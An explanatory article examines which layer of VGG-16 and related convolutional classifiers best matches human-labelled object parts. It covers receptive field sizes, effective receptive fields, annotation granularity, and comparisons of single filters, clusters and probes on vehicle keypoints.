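# Which layer of a convolutional image classifier best matches human concepts: receptive field size and the granularity of annotated parts

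## What does it mean for a layer to match a human concept?

A convolutional neural network turns an image into a label, such as "car" or "horse", through a series of layers. Each layer repeats one small calculation across the picture, using the numbers from the previous layer, and training on labelled photographs sets the weights in those calculations. Although nobody tells the network what a wheel is, researchers have found individual responses inside trained classifiers that rise when something people can name appears in the image. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes one in an object classifier that detects bicycle wheels.

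Early layers respond to tiny patches of the image and late layers to large ones. The layer where human concepts are easiest to find might therefore reflect how the network works, or it might mostly reflect the size of the things people chose to label. Comparing layers requires a definition of a match, and the main studies used different definitions.

### The layers of VGG-16

Much of the evidence comes from VGG-16, one of several networks that Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built to test how much depth alone improves accuracy (*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*). They trained it on 1.3 million labelled photographs from ImageNet to sort images into 1,000 classes. The network takes a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through thirteen convolutional layers, arranged in five blocks. Each block ends with a pooling step that keeps the largest value in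 every 2 × 2 square, which halves the grid's height and width.

| Block | Convolutional layers | Filters in each | Grid after pooling | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 112 × 112 | pool1 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 56 × 56 | pool2 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 28 × 28 | pool3 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | pool4 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 7 × 7 | pool5 |

The last convolution before pool5 is called conv5_3. Three fully connected layers follow pool5, with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs, and each output depends on the whole image. These layers have no spatial grid for locating a part such as a wheel, so researchers look for parts mainly in the convolutional layers.

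A convolutional layer might receive a grey picture of 5 × 5 pixels whose two left columns are dark (0) and whose three right columns are bright (1). The layer slides a filter, a small grid of weights, over the picture. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. If the filter is 3 × 3, with −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and +1 on the right, the sum is 3 wherever the filter straddles the border between dark and bright, and 0 where it lies wholly on the bright side. The sums from the filter's nine possible positions form a 3 × 3 grid in which every row is 3, 3, 0. This grid is the filter's feature map, and it records where a vertical edge occurs. A second filter, with +1 in all nine places, measures brightness, and each row of its feature map is 3, 6, 9.

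The two maps have the values (3, 3) at the top left corner and (0, 9) at the top right corner. Each pair is a feature vector, which consists of the responses of all filters of a layer at one position.

VGG-16 does this on a larger scale. It sets negative sums to zero and pads the borders so that convolution doesn't change the grid's size. A filter in a deeper layer has weights for every feature map in the previous layer, so one in the fifth block adds up 3 × 3 × 512 products. The output of pool4 is 512 feature maps of 14 × 14 numbers, or equivalently 196 feature vectors of 512 numbers. Each vector depends on a limited square of the input, called its receptive field.

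### Concepts and their granularity

In this line of work, a concept is anything people have labelled in images. Bau and colleagues sort concepts into six kinds: colours (red), textures (striped), materials (wood), parts (leg), objects (cat) and scenes (kitchen). Parts are the most studied kind in work on objects. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari, 2016) defines a semantic part as an object region that people can interpret, such as a wheel.

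The same pixels can have several correct names. An annotator could correctly label the middle of a car's wheel "car", "wheel" or "wheel hub". *Granularity* is how finely annotators divide an object, and hence how large the labelled regions are. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) describes a collection of densely labelled scenes with an explicit hierarchy of parts, in which a rim is part of a wheel and the wheel is part of a car.

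Part labels are much more detailed for some objects than for others, and not for any deep reason. In the ADE20K vocabulary listed in *Visual Recognition by Request* (2022), a car has nine parts, including the windshield and bumper, while a van has only wheels. The part lists in *Cityscapes-Panoptic-Parts and PASCAL-Panoptic-Parts datasets for Scene Understanding* (2020) separate a cat's paws from its legs and split a cow's legs into upper and lower halves, but give chairs and tables no parts. A layer that responds sharply to wheel rims would score poorly against labels that mark only the whole wheel, even though nothing would be wrong with the layer.

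Experimenters also make labels coarser after annotation. Bau and colleagues dropped positional distinctions such as "left" and "top". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, merged a car's four wheels into one class and its left and right headlights into another, because local image patches are too small to show which is which. This is reasonable, but it adjusts the labels slightly to suit the network they are used to evaluate.

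### Three senses of "match"

In the most demanding sense, a layer matches a concept if *one filter fires on the concept*. To test this, Bau and colleagues find the level that each filter's responses exceed at only 0.5 per cent of positions across all the images. They enlarge the feature map to the size of the image, mark every pixel above that level, and compare the marked pixels with those labelled for each concept. Filters that match parts in this sense are fairly rare. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues showed people the ten images per object class that most excited each filter of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with five convolutional layers. On average, only about 7 per cent of filters corresponded to a semantic part. Another 10 per cent or so responded consistently to something else, such as a colour, a piece of a part or several parts together.

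In a looser sense, a layer matches a concept if *a weighted sum of its filters predicts the concept*. To test this, the experimenter freezes the network and fits a probe, a simple classifier or detector, to the layer's responses. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) gives each filter *k* a weight *w*ₖ for each concept. It assigns a location to the concept if the weights of the filters that exceed their thresholds there add up to more than zero. Choosing a single filter is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

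In AlexNet's first convolutional layer, the weighted sum of filters outlined 91.6 per cent of concepts at least as well as the best single filter. The figure fell to 75.7 per cent in the fifth layer. Even for plain colours, the gain was up to fourfold. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the cases where the weighted sum did worse to concepts with very few training examples and to objects that fill less than 1 per cent of the image, so the drop with depth is partly a weakness of the probe. Because the advantage of combining filters varies from layer to layer, a ranking of layers by single filters may differ from a ranking by weighted sums.

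Wang and colleagues asked whether *a cluster of feature vectors coincides with the concept*. They ran VGG-16 on cropped images of one class, such as cars, collected feature vectors from many positions, scaled each to length 1, and grouped similar ones with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. They call each cluster a visual concept. Its centre is a list of 512 numbers at pool4, and any new feature vector close enough to the centre counts as a detection. The experimenter uses labels only after the clusters are formed, to find the one that best detects wheels, for example.

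An experiment by Bau and colleagues, designed for another purpose, shows how much these senses can differ in practice. They replaced the 256 filters in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes with random mixtures of all 256, using a rotation that preserves every distance between feature vectors. The number of distinct concepts with a filter of their own fell by 80 per cent. But a weighted sum of the raw responses can undo a rotation by changing its weights, and clusters keep their shape when all distances stay the same, so by either standard the layer would have matched human concepts exactly as well as before.

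A weighted sum can also pick out a concept that does not form a cluster. The weighted sum needs the concept's feature vectors to lie on one side of a dividing plane, whereas a cluster needs them to lie near each other. For example, a layer's vectors might differ mainly by shape and so cluster into wheels and windows. If they also vary slightly but consistently with colour, a probe can still pick out red. None of the three kinds of match shows that the network uses the concept to classify the image, since a probe may read out information that the later layers do not use.

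### Scoring a match

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how closely two regions match by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. If a labelled box is 100 × 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size is shifted 50 pixels to the right, they share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so the IoU is 0.33. A difference in size also lowers the IoU, even when the prediction is in the right place. If a headlight fills 40 × 40 pixels and the prediction is a 100 × 100 box centred on it, the IoU is 1,600 / 10,000, or 0.16.

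Bau and colleagues add up the pixels shared by filter and label over all relevant images, divide by the summed unions, and call a filter a detector if the result exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low. If filter and label each mark 13,000 pixels, an overlap of just over 1,000 is enough. They report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but leave the ordering of networks stable. However, a filter that marks only 0.5 per cent of all pixels cannot exceed the threshold for a very common concept, such as a colour that covers more than about 12.5 per cent of them, even if every pixel it marks has that colour (0.5 / 12.5 = 0.04).

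Average precision (AP) scores a detector that ranks its detections by confidence. Suppose the test images contain four wheels and the detector returns five locations, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, so at the three correct detections it is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4. The detector misses the fourth wheel, which contributes 0. The AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Published protocols differ slightly in how they average. The mean AP over several parts is called the mAP.

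Wang and colleagues used this score to compare the three senses on one layer, pool4 of VGG-16. On seven labelled points of cars, the best single filters reached an mAP of 0.38, the best clusters 0.45, and a supervised linear classifier, which is a weighted sum, 0.58. The gap depends heavily on the part. All three methods detected wheels well (0.86, 0.92 and 0.97), but for headlights the scores were 0.38, 0.41 and 0.76. Pool4 clearly contained information about headlights, much of which the single filters and clusters missed.

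An AP also depends on what counts as a correct detection. Wang and colleagues accept a detection if its centre falls within 56 pixels of the labelled position, on images whose short side is 224 pixels. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues require an IoU of at least 0.4 with the labelled box. The oversized box around the headlight is correct under the first rule but not the second, so the rule determines whether a layer's responding to regions larger than the part lowers its AP.

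### The annotated collections

Five sets of labels recur in the experiments. *Beyond PASCAL* (Xiang, Mottaghi and Savarese, 2014) introduced PASCAL3D+ to study the pose of objects in three dimensions. Annotators aligned a computer model with each object and marked the model's landmarks, or keypoints, in the photograph. Wang and colleagues found these keypoints too sparse to explain most of their clusters, and annotated six kinds of vehicle themselves to create ImageNetPart. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a successor, VehicleSemanticParts. *Detect What You Can* (Chen, Mottaghi and colleagues, 2014) introduced PASCAL-Part to help detect animals by their body parts when the whole animal was hard to make out. Bau and colleagues compiled Broden from existing collections, including ADE20K and PASCAL-Part.

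| Collection | Source | What people annotated | How finely | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL3D+ keypoints | Xiang and colleagues | Landmarks on 12 kinds of rigid object, mostly corners | Roughly ten per vehicle | Points |
| ImageNetPart | Wang and colleagues, 2015 | Parts of six kinds of vehicle | 35 parts for cars, 17 for aeroplanes | Boxes |
| VehicleSemanticParts | Wang and colleagues, 2017 | Parts of the same six vehicles | From 10 parts for buses to 39 for cars | Squares of 100 × 100 pixels |
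| PASCAL-Part | Chen and colleagues | Parts of animals, vehicles and other objects | From a torso down to a single eye | Pixel masks, with boxes |
| Broden | Bau and colleagues | Six kinds of concept | 11 colours, 47 textures, 32 materials, 234 parts, 584 objects, 468 scenes | Pixel masks; whole-image labels for textures and scenes |

The two vehicle collections include some "parts" that people would not name. Alongside wheels and headlights, the car list has "side mirror and side window and wind shield" as one item, because the labels were meant to cover nearly every pixel of the vehicle. VehicleSemanticParts also marks every part with a square of the same size, so a headlight gets the same square as a stretch of side body. Each side of the square is nearly half as long as the short side of the rescaled image. PASCAL-Part instead follows the outline of each part, so an eye is small and a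 torso is large. Keypoints have no extent, so they can show only whether a detector responds in the right place.

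## How much of the image does each layer see?

The 100 × 100 squares that mark parts in VehicleSemanticParts are the same size as the image region that can affect one position of pool4 in VGG-16. Both areas are measured in pixels, so they can be compared before running an experiment. The comparison is only a rough guide because pixels near the edge of a receptive field have much less influence than pixels in the middle.

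### Computing the receptive field

Let *r* be the side of a layer's receptive field in pixels, and let the stride *j* be the distance in input pixels between neighbouring positions. If a layer has filters or pooling windows of size *k* and moves them *s* positions at a time, then:

*r* (new) = *r* (old) + (*k* − 1) × *j* (old)

*j* (new) = *j* (old) × *s*

The first line holds because a window of size *k* spans *k* − 1 steps of the previous grid, and each step is *j* pixels long in the image (using the old value of *j*).

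Simonyan and Zisserman used 3 × 3 filters that move one position at a time and 2 × 2 pooling windows that move two. A single input pixel has *r* = 1 and *j* = 1. The first convolution of VGG-16 raises *r* to 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the second raises it to 5. The first pooling step adds 1 × 1, which makes 6, and doubles the stride to 2. Each convolution in the second block therefore adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, twice as many as in the first. Continuing in this way gives the following sizes in pixels:

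| Output | Added by each convolution in the block | Receptive field | Stride | Grid for a 224 × 224 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 112 × 112 |
| pool2 | 4 | 16 | 4 | 56 × 56 |
| pool3 | 8 | 44 | 8 | 28 × 28 |
| pool4 | 16 | 100 | 16 | 14 × 14 |
| conv5_3 | 32 | 196 | 16 | 14 × 14 |
| pool5 | 32 | 212 | 32 | 7 × 7 |

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, reduce the recursion to a single sum. Each layer contributes (*k* − 1) times the product of all earlier strides, and the total plus 1 is the receptive field. For VGG-16, the five blocks contribute 5, 10, 28, 56 and 112 pixels, so the last block accounts for more than half of the 212-pixel receptive field. Their software also gives 212 pixels and a stride of 32.

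The receptive field often extends beyond the image. The padding that Araujo and colleagues list for VGG-16 implies that only the middle one of pool5's 49 positions has a receptive field wholly inside a 224 × 224 image. The receptive field of a corner position covers just 122 × 122 pixels of the image, and the rest is padding.

### Comparing receptive fields with the parts of a car

The cropped car images of Wang and colleagues are 224 pixels on the short side. If that side spans the height of a 1.5-metre-tall car, one metre takes up about 149 pixels, and a wheel 65 centimetres across takes up 97. The table below applies the same arithmetic to a few other parts, using plausible guesses for their widths, and lists the first pooling stage whose receptive field is at least as wide as each part.

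| Part | Assumed width | Pixels, short side 224 | First stage to cover it | Pixels, short side 448 | First stage to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badge | 10 cm | 15 | pool2 | 30 | pool3 |
| Headlight | 25 cm | 37 | pool3 | 75 | pool4 |
| Wheel | 65 cm | 97 | pool4 | 194 | pool5 |
| Front door | 110 cm | 164 | pool5 | 329 | none |

Doubling the input size doubles the size of every part in pixels but does not change the receptive fields, which depend only on the architecture. Receptive fields roughly double from one pooling stage to the next, so each part then fits about one stage later. Likewise, parts of a smaller object fit at earlier stages. In an uncropped street photograph where the same car is only 100 pixels high, the wheel is 43 pixels across and just fits within pool3's receptive field.

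So how closely the wheel and pool4 match in size depends on how the experimenters prepared the images. Experiments would have to test whether changing the input size also changes which layer is best.

A layer also doesn't need to cover a whole part to detect it. An arc of tyre with some spokes is usually enough to identify a wheel. Wang and colleagues expected several of their clusters to respond to different or overlapping regions of the same part, because clusters and parts can differ in scale. The table therefore shows which layers could cover an entire part, but not which layer detects it most easily.

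### Why central pixels matter more

The receptive field computed above includes every pixel that can affect the response, however slightly. The *effective* receptive field is the smaller region that has a noticeable influence. However, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the full region, which most later work calls the theoretical receptive field.

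The difference comes from the number of paths through the network. With two convolutional layers with filters of size 3, five input pixels in a single row can affect a given output. The outermost pixel on each side has one path to that output, the next has two, and the central pixel has three. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so the central pixel has nine paths and a corner pixel has one. With ten layers, the central pixel of the row has 8,953 paths, and the outermost pixel still has one.

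*Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a pixel's influence as the partial derivative of the output with respect to that pixel, which measures how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. In a network without nonlinearities, you can calculate this influence by multiplying the weights along each path from the pixel to the output, then adding up the products. If all weights equal 1, the influence equals the number of paths.

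Dividing by the total number of paths turns the counts into probabilities. They are the same probabilities as for a walker who takes *n* random steps, one per layer, and moves left, stays put or moves right with equal chance each time. By the central limit theorem, the walker's final position approximately follows a bell curve when *n* is large. For filters of size *k*, its standard deviation is

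√(*n*(*k*² − 1) / 12)

The effective receptive field therefore grows with the square root of depth, while the theoretical one grows in proportion to depth. For ten layers of 3 × 3 filters, the standard deviation is 2.6 pixels. About 95 per cent of the influence along the row falls within two standard deviations of the centre, a band about 10 pixels wide, or half the theoretical 21. For forty layers the band is about 21 pixels wide, a quarter of the theoretical 81.

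Real weights are not all equal to 1. Luo and colleagues show that with random weights of mean zero, the influences average zero, but their variance has the same bell shape across the input. Setting negative responses to zero, as VGG-16 does, changes the result only by a constant factor, assuming the responses are symmetric around zero and independent of the weights. These assumptions are reasonable for an untrained network but much less so for a trained one.

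One test of the theory sets the gradient to 1 at the centre of a network's output and to 0 everywhere else, then propagates it back to the input. In artificial networks of varying depth, the width of the effective receptive field scaled as depth to the power 0.56, close to the predicted 0.5. The ratio of this width to the theoretical width scaled as depth to the power −0.43, close to the predicted −0.5.

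Luo and colleagues found that training widened the effective receptive field of a residual network (ResNet), whose skip connections carry a layer's input past it. They trained the network to label every pixel of street scenes. The theoretical receptive field of its top layer was 505 pixels wide. The effective field was about 100 pixels wide before training and about 150 afterwards, still only 30 per cent of the theoretical width. They also found that skip connections make the effective receptive field smaller and that subsampling, such as pooling, makes it larger.

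The random-walk argument also gives a rough estimate for VGG-16. If a step in a given layer is *j* pixels long, each convolution adds 2*j*²/3 to the variance, and each pooling step adds *j*²/4, assuming every pixel in the window is equally likely to be the largest. The total variance gives central regions about 27 pixels wide at pool3, 55 at pool4 and 111 at pool5. These are all more than half the width of the full receptive field because the last block before each of these layers has the longest steps and adds most of the variance.

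On these figures, the 97-pixel wheel just fits pool4's theoretical receptive field but is much closer in size to pool5's effective one. Theoretical sizes alone are therefore not enough to determine which layer suits wheels, and neither is this estimate, because it ignores training. Wang and colleagues suspected that the gap between theoretical and effective sizes also made their pool5 clusters look less tight.

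### Measuring receptive fields with an occluder

A more direct way to find the region that matters is to cover pieces of the image and see whether the response changes. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two networks with the same AlexNet-type architecture, one trained to classify objects from ImageNet and the other to classify scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries.

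For each filter, they picked the images that excited it most from a set of 200,000. They then covered a small 11 × 11 patch of each image with random pixels, moved the patch across the image three pixels at a time, and ran all of the roughly 5,000 altered copies through the network. Wherever covering the image changed the response a lot, the filter depended on that spot. Finally, they shifted the resulting maps so that the position of the strongest response lay at the centre, and averaged them. The results, as side lengths in pixels, were:

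| Layer | Theoretical | Measured, scene network | Measured, object network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 17.9 ± 1.6 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 36.7 ± 5.4 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 51.1 ± 9.9 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 60.4 ± 16.0 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 70.3 ± 21.6 |

The measured receptive field is 94 per cent of the theoretical size at pool1 and less than 40 per cent at pool5. Between conv3 and conv4, where the stride doesn't change, the theoretical receptive field grows by 32 pixels and the measured one by only 8 or 9. Luo and colleagues' theory predicts this slow growth when layers are added without subsampling.

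The average receptive field sizes of the two networks differ by less than 2 pixels at every layer, although the networks learned different tasks. This suggests that the architecture largely determines the average size, at least for these two tasks. Individual filters within a layer vary much more, so a single number for pool5 does not describe all of its filters. A pool5 filter 20 pixels below the average depends on a smaller region than the typical conv4 filter. The scene network also had nine pool5 filters that responded to people, some tuned to people at different scales.

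Zhou and colleagues also asked online workers what each filter responded to, showing them the 60 image segments that activated it most strongly. The workers named the segments' common theme and marked any that didn't fit. They then assigned the theme to one of six levels, from simple elements and colours up to whole scenes. About 60 per cent of the filters in each layer had a theme that fitted more than 75 per cent of their segments. Among these, early layers had more filters for colours and simple elements, and later layers had more for objects and scenes. In the object network, filters for object parts were most common around conv4, where the measured receptive field is about 60 pixels.

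Later layers in this network have both larger receptive fields and more processing behind them, and the workers' answers don't show which one matters. So they don't establish that parts are about 60 pixels wide, or that conv4 matches parts for this reason. The task mattered too. The scene network had more filters for whole objects than the object network did, even though their measured receptive fields were nearly the same size.

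### Newer convolutional networks

Theoretical receptive fields have grown so much since VGG-16 that they are now a poor guide to what a layer responds to. Araujo and colleagues list 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, both far wider than a 224-pixel image. Measured receptive fields are much smaller. *UniConvNet* (Wang and Xi, 2025) mapped the influence of input pixels in ResNet-101 and found a small, bell-shaped region around the centre.

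*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* (2026) computed the standard deviation of the influence on the central position at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages, for each of 5,000 photographs. It grew by a factor of 2.29 on average from one stage to the next, while the stride doubled. The estimate above for VGG-16 gives a factor of about 2 for each of the last two pooling stages. The old rule of thumb that each stage responds to regions about twice as wide as the one before therefore holds fairly well in a deeper, trained network.

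In networks with very large filters, a layer's depth is a less reliable guide to the size of the parts it can cover. *WBMM* (2026) traces the growth in filter size from 7 × 7 in ConvNeXt (2022) to 31 × 31 in RepLKNet and 101 × 101 in PeLK (2024). A single 31 × 31 filter in VGG-16's third block, where the stride is 4, would add 30 × 4 = 120 pixels to the receptive field, more than the whole receptive field of pool4. A fairly early layer in such a network could therefore take in an entire wheel.

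A larger region isn't always more useful. Wang and Xi compared two versions of their own network with about the same number of weights. The version with filters of 7, 9 and 11 pixels classified 82.7 per cent of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 81.8 per cent for the version with filters of 27, 29 and 31 pixels. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) describes a similar limit in networks that trace blood vessels. Once larger filters stopped improving the results, the effective receptive field largely stopped growing, although it was still smaller than the theoretical one. Both results fit the earlier finding that training changes the effective receptive field, so the architecture alone isn't enough to calculate it reliably.

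### A wider view on a coarser grid

In VGG-16, each position in a deeper layer covers more of the image, but there are fewer positions. At pool5, neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart, so the 15-pixel badge fits inside a single grid cell. If part of the air grille falls in the same cell, one feature vector has to represent both. That vector may still indicate that a badge is present, but it can't locate the badge more precisely than the cell. At pool3, the badge spans about two positions in each direction, but each position covers only 44 pixels, which is too small for a whole wheel.

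How much the coarse grid lowers a detector's score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a detector places a box of the right size at the grid position nearest to a headlight 37 pixels square. At pool5, the box can be off by up to 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or about 23 pixels diagonally. That easily satisfies the 56-pixel rule of Wang and colleagues, but the IoU with the labelled box can fall to 0.19, below the 0.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues require. The lowest IoU is 0.44 at pool4 and 0.66 at pool3, and both pass. A detector that learns to correct the position of its boxes can avoid some of this loss.

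*Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks* reports that, in a modern object detector, replacing a finer layer's features with a coarse signal computed with help from the next stage lowered the average precision for small objects from 21.4 to 15.4 per cent. Keeping the fine features and using the coarse signal only to strengthen or weaken them raised it to 22.4 per cent. The coarse signal was evidently informative, but it couldn't replace the finer grid.

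VGG-16 makes it possible to partly separate the effect of receptive field size from that of grid resolution. Pool4 and conv5_3 have the same 14 × 14 grid, but their receptive fields are 100 and 196 pixels wide. If a part is easier to detect at pool4 than at conv5_3, a finer grid can't be the reason, although the three extra convolutions might be. Between conv5_3 and pool5, the receptive field grows by only 16 pixels while the stride doubles, so a drop in the score there points to the coarser grid or to the values that pooling discards.

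## Which VGG-16 layer best detects annotated vehicle parts?

In 2015, Wang and colleagues compared three layers of VGG-16 on seven car keypoints. Detectors built from pool5 reached an mAP of 0.47, those from pool4 0.45, and those from pool3 only 0.29. They still used pool4 for almost everything else because they judged by eye that its visual concepts fitted the annotations best. The scores are a good reason to rule out pool3 but very little reason to prefer pool4 to pool5.

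### From feature vectors to part detectors

Wang and colleagues build their detectors by clustering feature vectors from cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle, so VGG-16 needs no further training after ImageNet. They sample the vectors at random positions. In the 2017 continuation, *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, they took 100 vectors per image, about a third of the 294 that pool4 produces for a 336 × 224 pixel crop.

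Next, they scale every vector to length 1. With only two filters, the vectors (3, 3) and (6, 6) would both become (0.71, 0.71), so scaling removes the overall strength of the responses but keeps their proportions. They found this step critical for clustering, but it made hardly any difference for single filters (an mAP of 0.37 with scaling and 0.38 without). They guess that a feature vector's direction, rather than its length, carries the visual information.

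K-means then sorts the vectors into *K* clusters. It starts with *K* centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until little changes. Wang and colleagues set *K* to the number of filters in the layer, which is 256 at pool3 and 512 at pool4 and pool5. The algorithm does not use a vector's position in the image, so vectors from wheels on the left and right can end up in the same cluster.

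With that many clusters, some are near-duplicates. To find them, Wang and colleagues use the Davies–Bouldin index, which for cluster *k* is

DB(*k*) = max over *m* ≠ *k* of (σₖ + σₘ) / ‖**f**ₖ − **f**ₘ‖

Here **f**ₖ is the centre of cluster *k* and σₖ measures how far its vectors typically lie from that centre. If two clusters each have a spread of 0.3, the ratio is 1.2 when their centres are 0.5 apart and 0.6 when they are 1.0 apart. A high value means a cluster overlaps with a neighbour, and the algorithm keeps merging such clusters until the index falls below a threshold. For cars, merging reduced the 512 pool4 clusters to 176.

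Each remaining cluster is a visual concept, which fires wherever a feature vector lies within a chosen threshold distance of its centre. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 at an angle θ is 2(1 − cos θ), so a limit on distance also limits the angle. In 2017, Wang and colleagues found that at a threshold of about 0.7, or roughly 41 degrees, most pixels of a vehicle activated only a few visual concepts. With a lower threshold, most pixels activated none.

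Several neighbouring positions usually respond to the same wheel, so the method keeps the strongest detection and suppresses the others nearby. Wang and colleagues raise the threshold step by step to get more detections, compute an AP from them, and keep the cluster with the highest AP for each keypoint.

The scoring rule accepts any detection within 56 pixels of the label, which is generous. A circle of that radius covers about 13 per cent of a 336 × 224 crop, so a detection placed at random would often be counted as correct. This tolerance also removes most of the penalty for pool5's coarse grid. Choosing the best of 176 clusters by the same score that is reported also inflates the results slightly, and more so for layers with more clusters.

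### The three pooling stages compared

These are the scores for cars. The row that averages two keypoints has a pool3 value worked out from the mAP.

| Keypoint | pool3 | pool4 | pool5 | Change from pool4 to pool5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.83 | −0.09 |
| Windshield | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.61 | +0.10 |
| Headlight | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.55 | +0.14 |
| Rear light | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
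| Side | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 | +0.11 |
| Rear window and front, averaged | 0.15 | 0.37 | 0.36 | −0.01 |
| mAP of all seven | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.47 | +0.02 |

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to receptive field size. They suggest that the receptive field of pool3 is too small to cover an entire part, while pool4 suits small parts such as wheels and pool5 suits big ones such as windshields. They had not expected pool5 to do as well as pool4 overall.

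Pool3 is clearly worse. Its clustering started with only 256 clusters, but that doesn't come close to explaining the gap of 0.16, because starting pool4 with 256 clusters instead of 512 lowered its unmerged mAP only from 0.48 to 0.45.

It is harder to tell whether pool3 does worse because its receptive field is too small. By the earlier estimate, a wheel is about 97 pixels across in these crops, and a pool3 position covers only 44. Yet pool3 detects wheels with an AP of 0.80, higher than any layer's score for any other keypoint. A headlight, at about 37 pixels, fits inside pool3's receptive field, but pool3's AP for headlights is 0.22. So whether the receptive field covers a whole part doesn't by itself determine how well the layer detects it. Pool3 also has three fewer convolutions before it than pool4, and this experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of receptive field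 size.

Part size explains the changes from pool4 to pool5 less well. Headlights are among the smallest parts in the table but gain the most at pool5, while rear lights, which are similar in size, lose. If pool5 recognised headlights better because it also takes in the grille and bumper around them, rear lights should gain from their surroundings too.

Even the "big" parts are labelled as points. According to the 2017 description, the windshield keypoints mark its corners, and a corner has no size for a receptive field to match. Pool5 may well detect a corner more easily because it covers more of the nearby glass, roof and bonnet, but that advantage would come from seeing the surroundings and could apply equally to small parts.

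The average gain from pool4 to pool5 is only 0.026. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, but treating the seven keypoints as a sample gives a standard error of about 0.035. Without the headlight, the average gain is less than 0.01. These results cover one kind of vehicle, and Wang and colleagues left the other classes for future work.

### Choices that matter more than the layer

Several other changes that Wang and colleagues tried on the same car keypoints affected the score more than switching from pool4 to pool5 did.

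| Change | mAP before | mAP after |
|---|---|---|
| pool3 to pool4 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| pool4 to pool5 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| pool4: no merging (512 clusters instead of 176) | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| pool4: 512 unmerged clusters instead of 64 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| pool4: supervised classifier instead of clusters | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| pool4: each keypoint scored in its best viewpoint | 0.45 | 0.67 |

Without merging, pool4 scores slightly higher than pool5 does with merging in the layer comparison. Skipping the merging step for pool4 is therefore enough to reverse the order of the two published figures, but pool5 might also have scored higher without merging, so this doesn't show that pool4 is the better layer. In 2017, Wang and colleagues described the differences between merged and unmerged clusters as fairly small, and by that standard the difference between pool4 and pool5 is small too.

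The headlight again stands out, with its AP at pool4 rising from 0.41 to 0.53 without merging, close to pool5's 0.55. With only 64 clusters, the headlight's AP falls to 0.29, while the wheel's stays at 0.93. Perhaps wheels look distinctive enough to get their own cluster even when there are few clusters, whereas headlights share one with other shiny or rounded patches until the clustering becomes finer. If so, the number of clusters acts much like the granularity of the labels, since it sets how finely the experimenter divides the layer's responses, just as annotators decide how finely to divide the car.

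Viewpoint had the largest effect. Wang and colleagues sorted the test images into five views, from front to rear, and recorded each keypoint's AP in the view where it was highest. AP rose from 0.41 to 0.73 for headlights and from 0.27 to 0.61 for rear windows. Picking the best view inflates these figures, but fixing the view probably also helps detection, because a photograph taken from the front has no rear lights to mistake for headlights. The layer, and so the receptive field, stayed the same. Pool4's low score for headlights is therefore mostly due to confusing them with similar things, not to the size of its receptive field.

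### How good are the clusters at pool4?

Wang and colleagues compared the clusters with single filters and a supervised classifier on all six vehicles. The classifier is a linear support vector machine trained on feature vectors from the labelled keypoints and from random background patches. Single filters scored lowest and the classifier highest on the other five vehicles, as they did on cars.

| Vehicle | Keypoints | Best single filter | Best cluster (merged) | Supervised classifier |
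|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 7 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Bicycle | 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Motorbike | 4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Bus | 6 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Train | 5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Aeroplane | 5 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The clusters beat single filters by 0.04 to 0.10, although the comparison is slightly uneven because merging lowers the clusters' scores somewhat. On motorbikes, unmerged clusters reach 0.51, close to the classifier's 0.56. But the classifier is well ahead on aeroplanes and trains, so pool4 must contain much information about those keypoints that doesn't form neat clusters.

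The main difficulty in using these baselines to choose a layer is that they cover only pool4. The classifier can put a high weight on the filters that separate a headlight from a rear light, even if those filters contribute little to the distances that K-means uses. This might help it more or less at pool5 than at pool4, so layers that tie under clustering could still differ under supervision.

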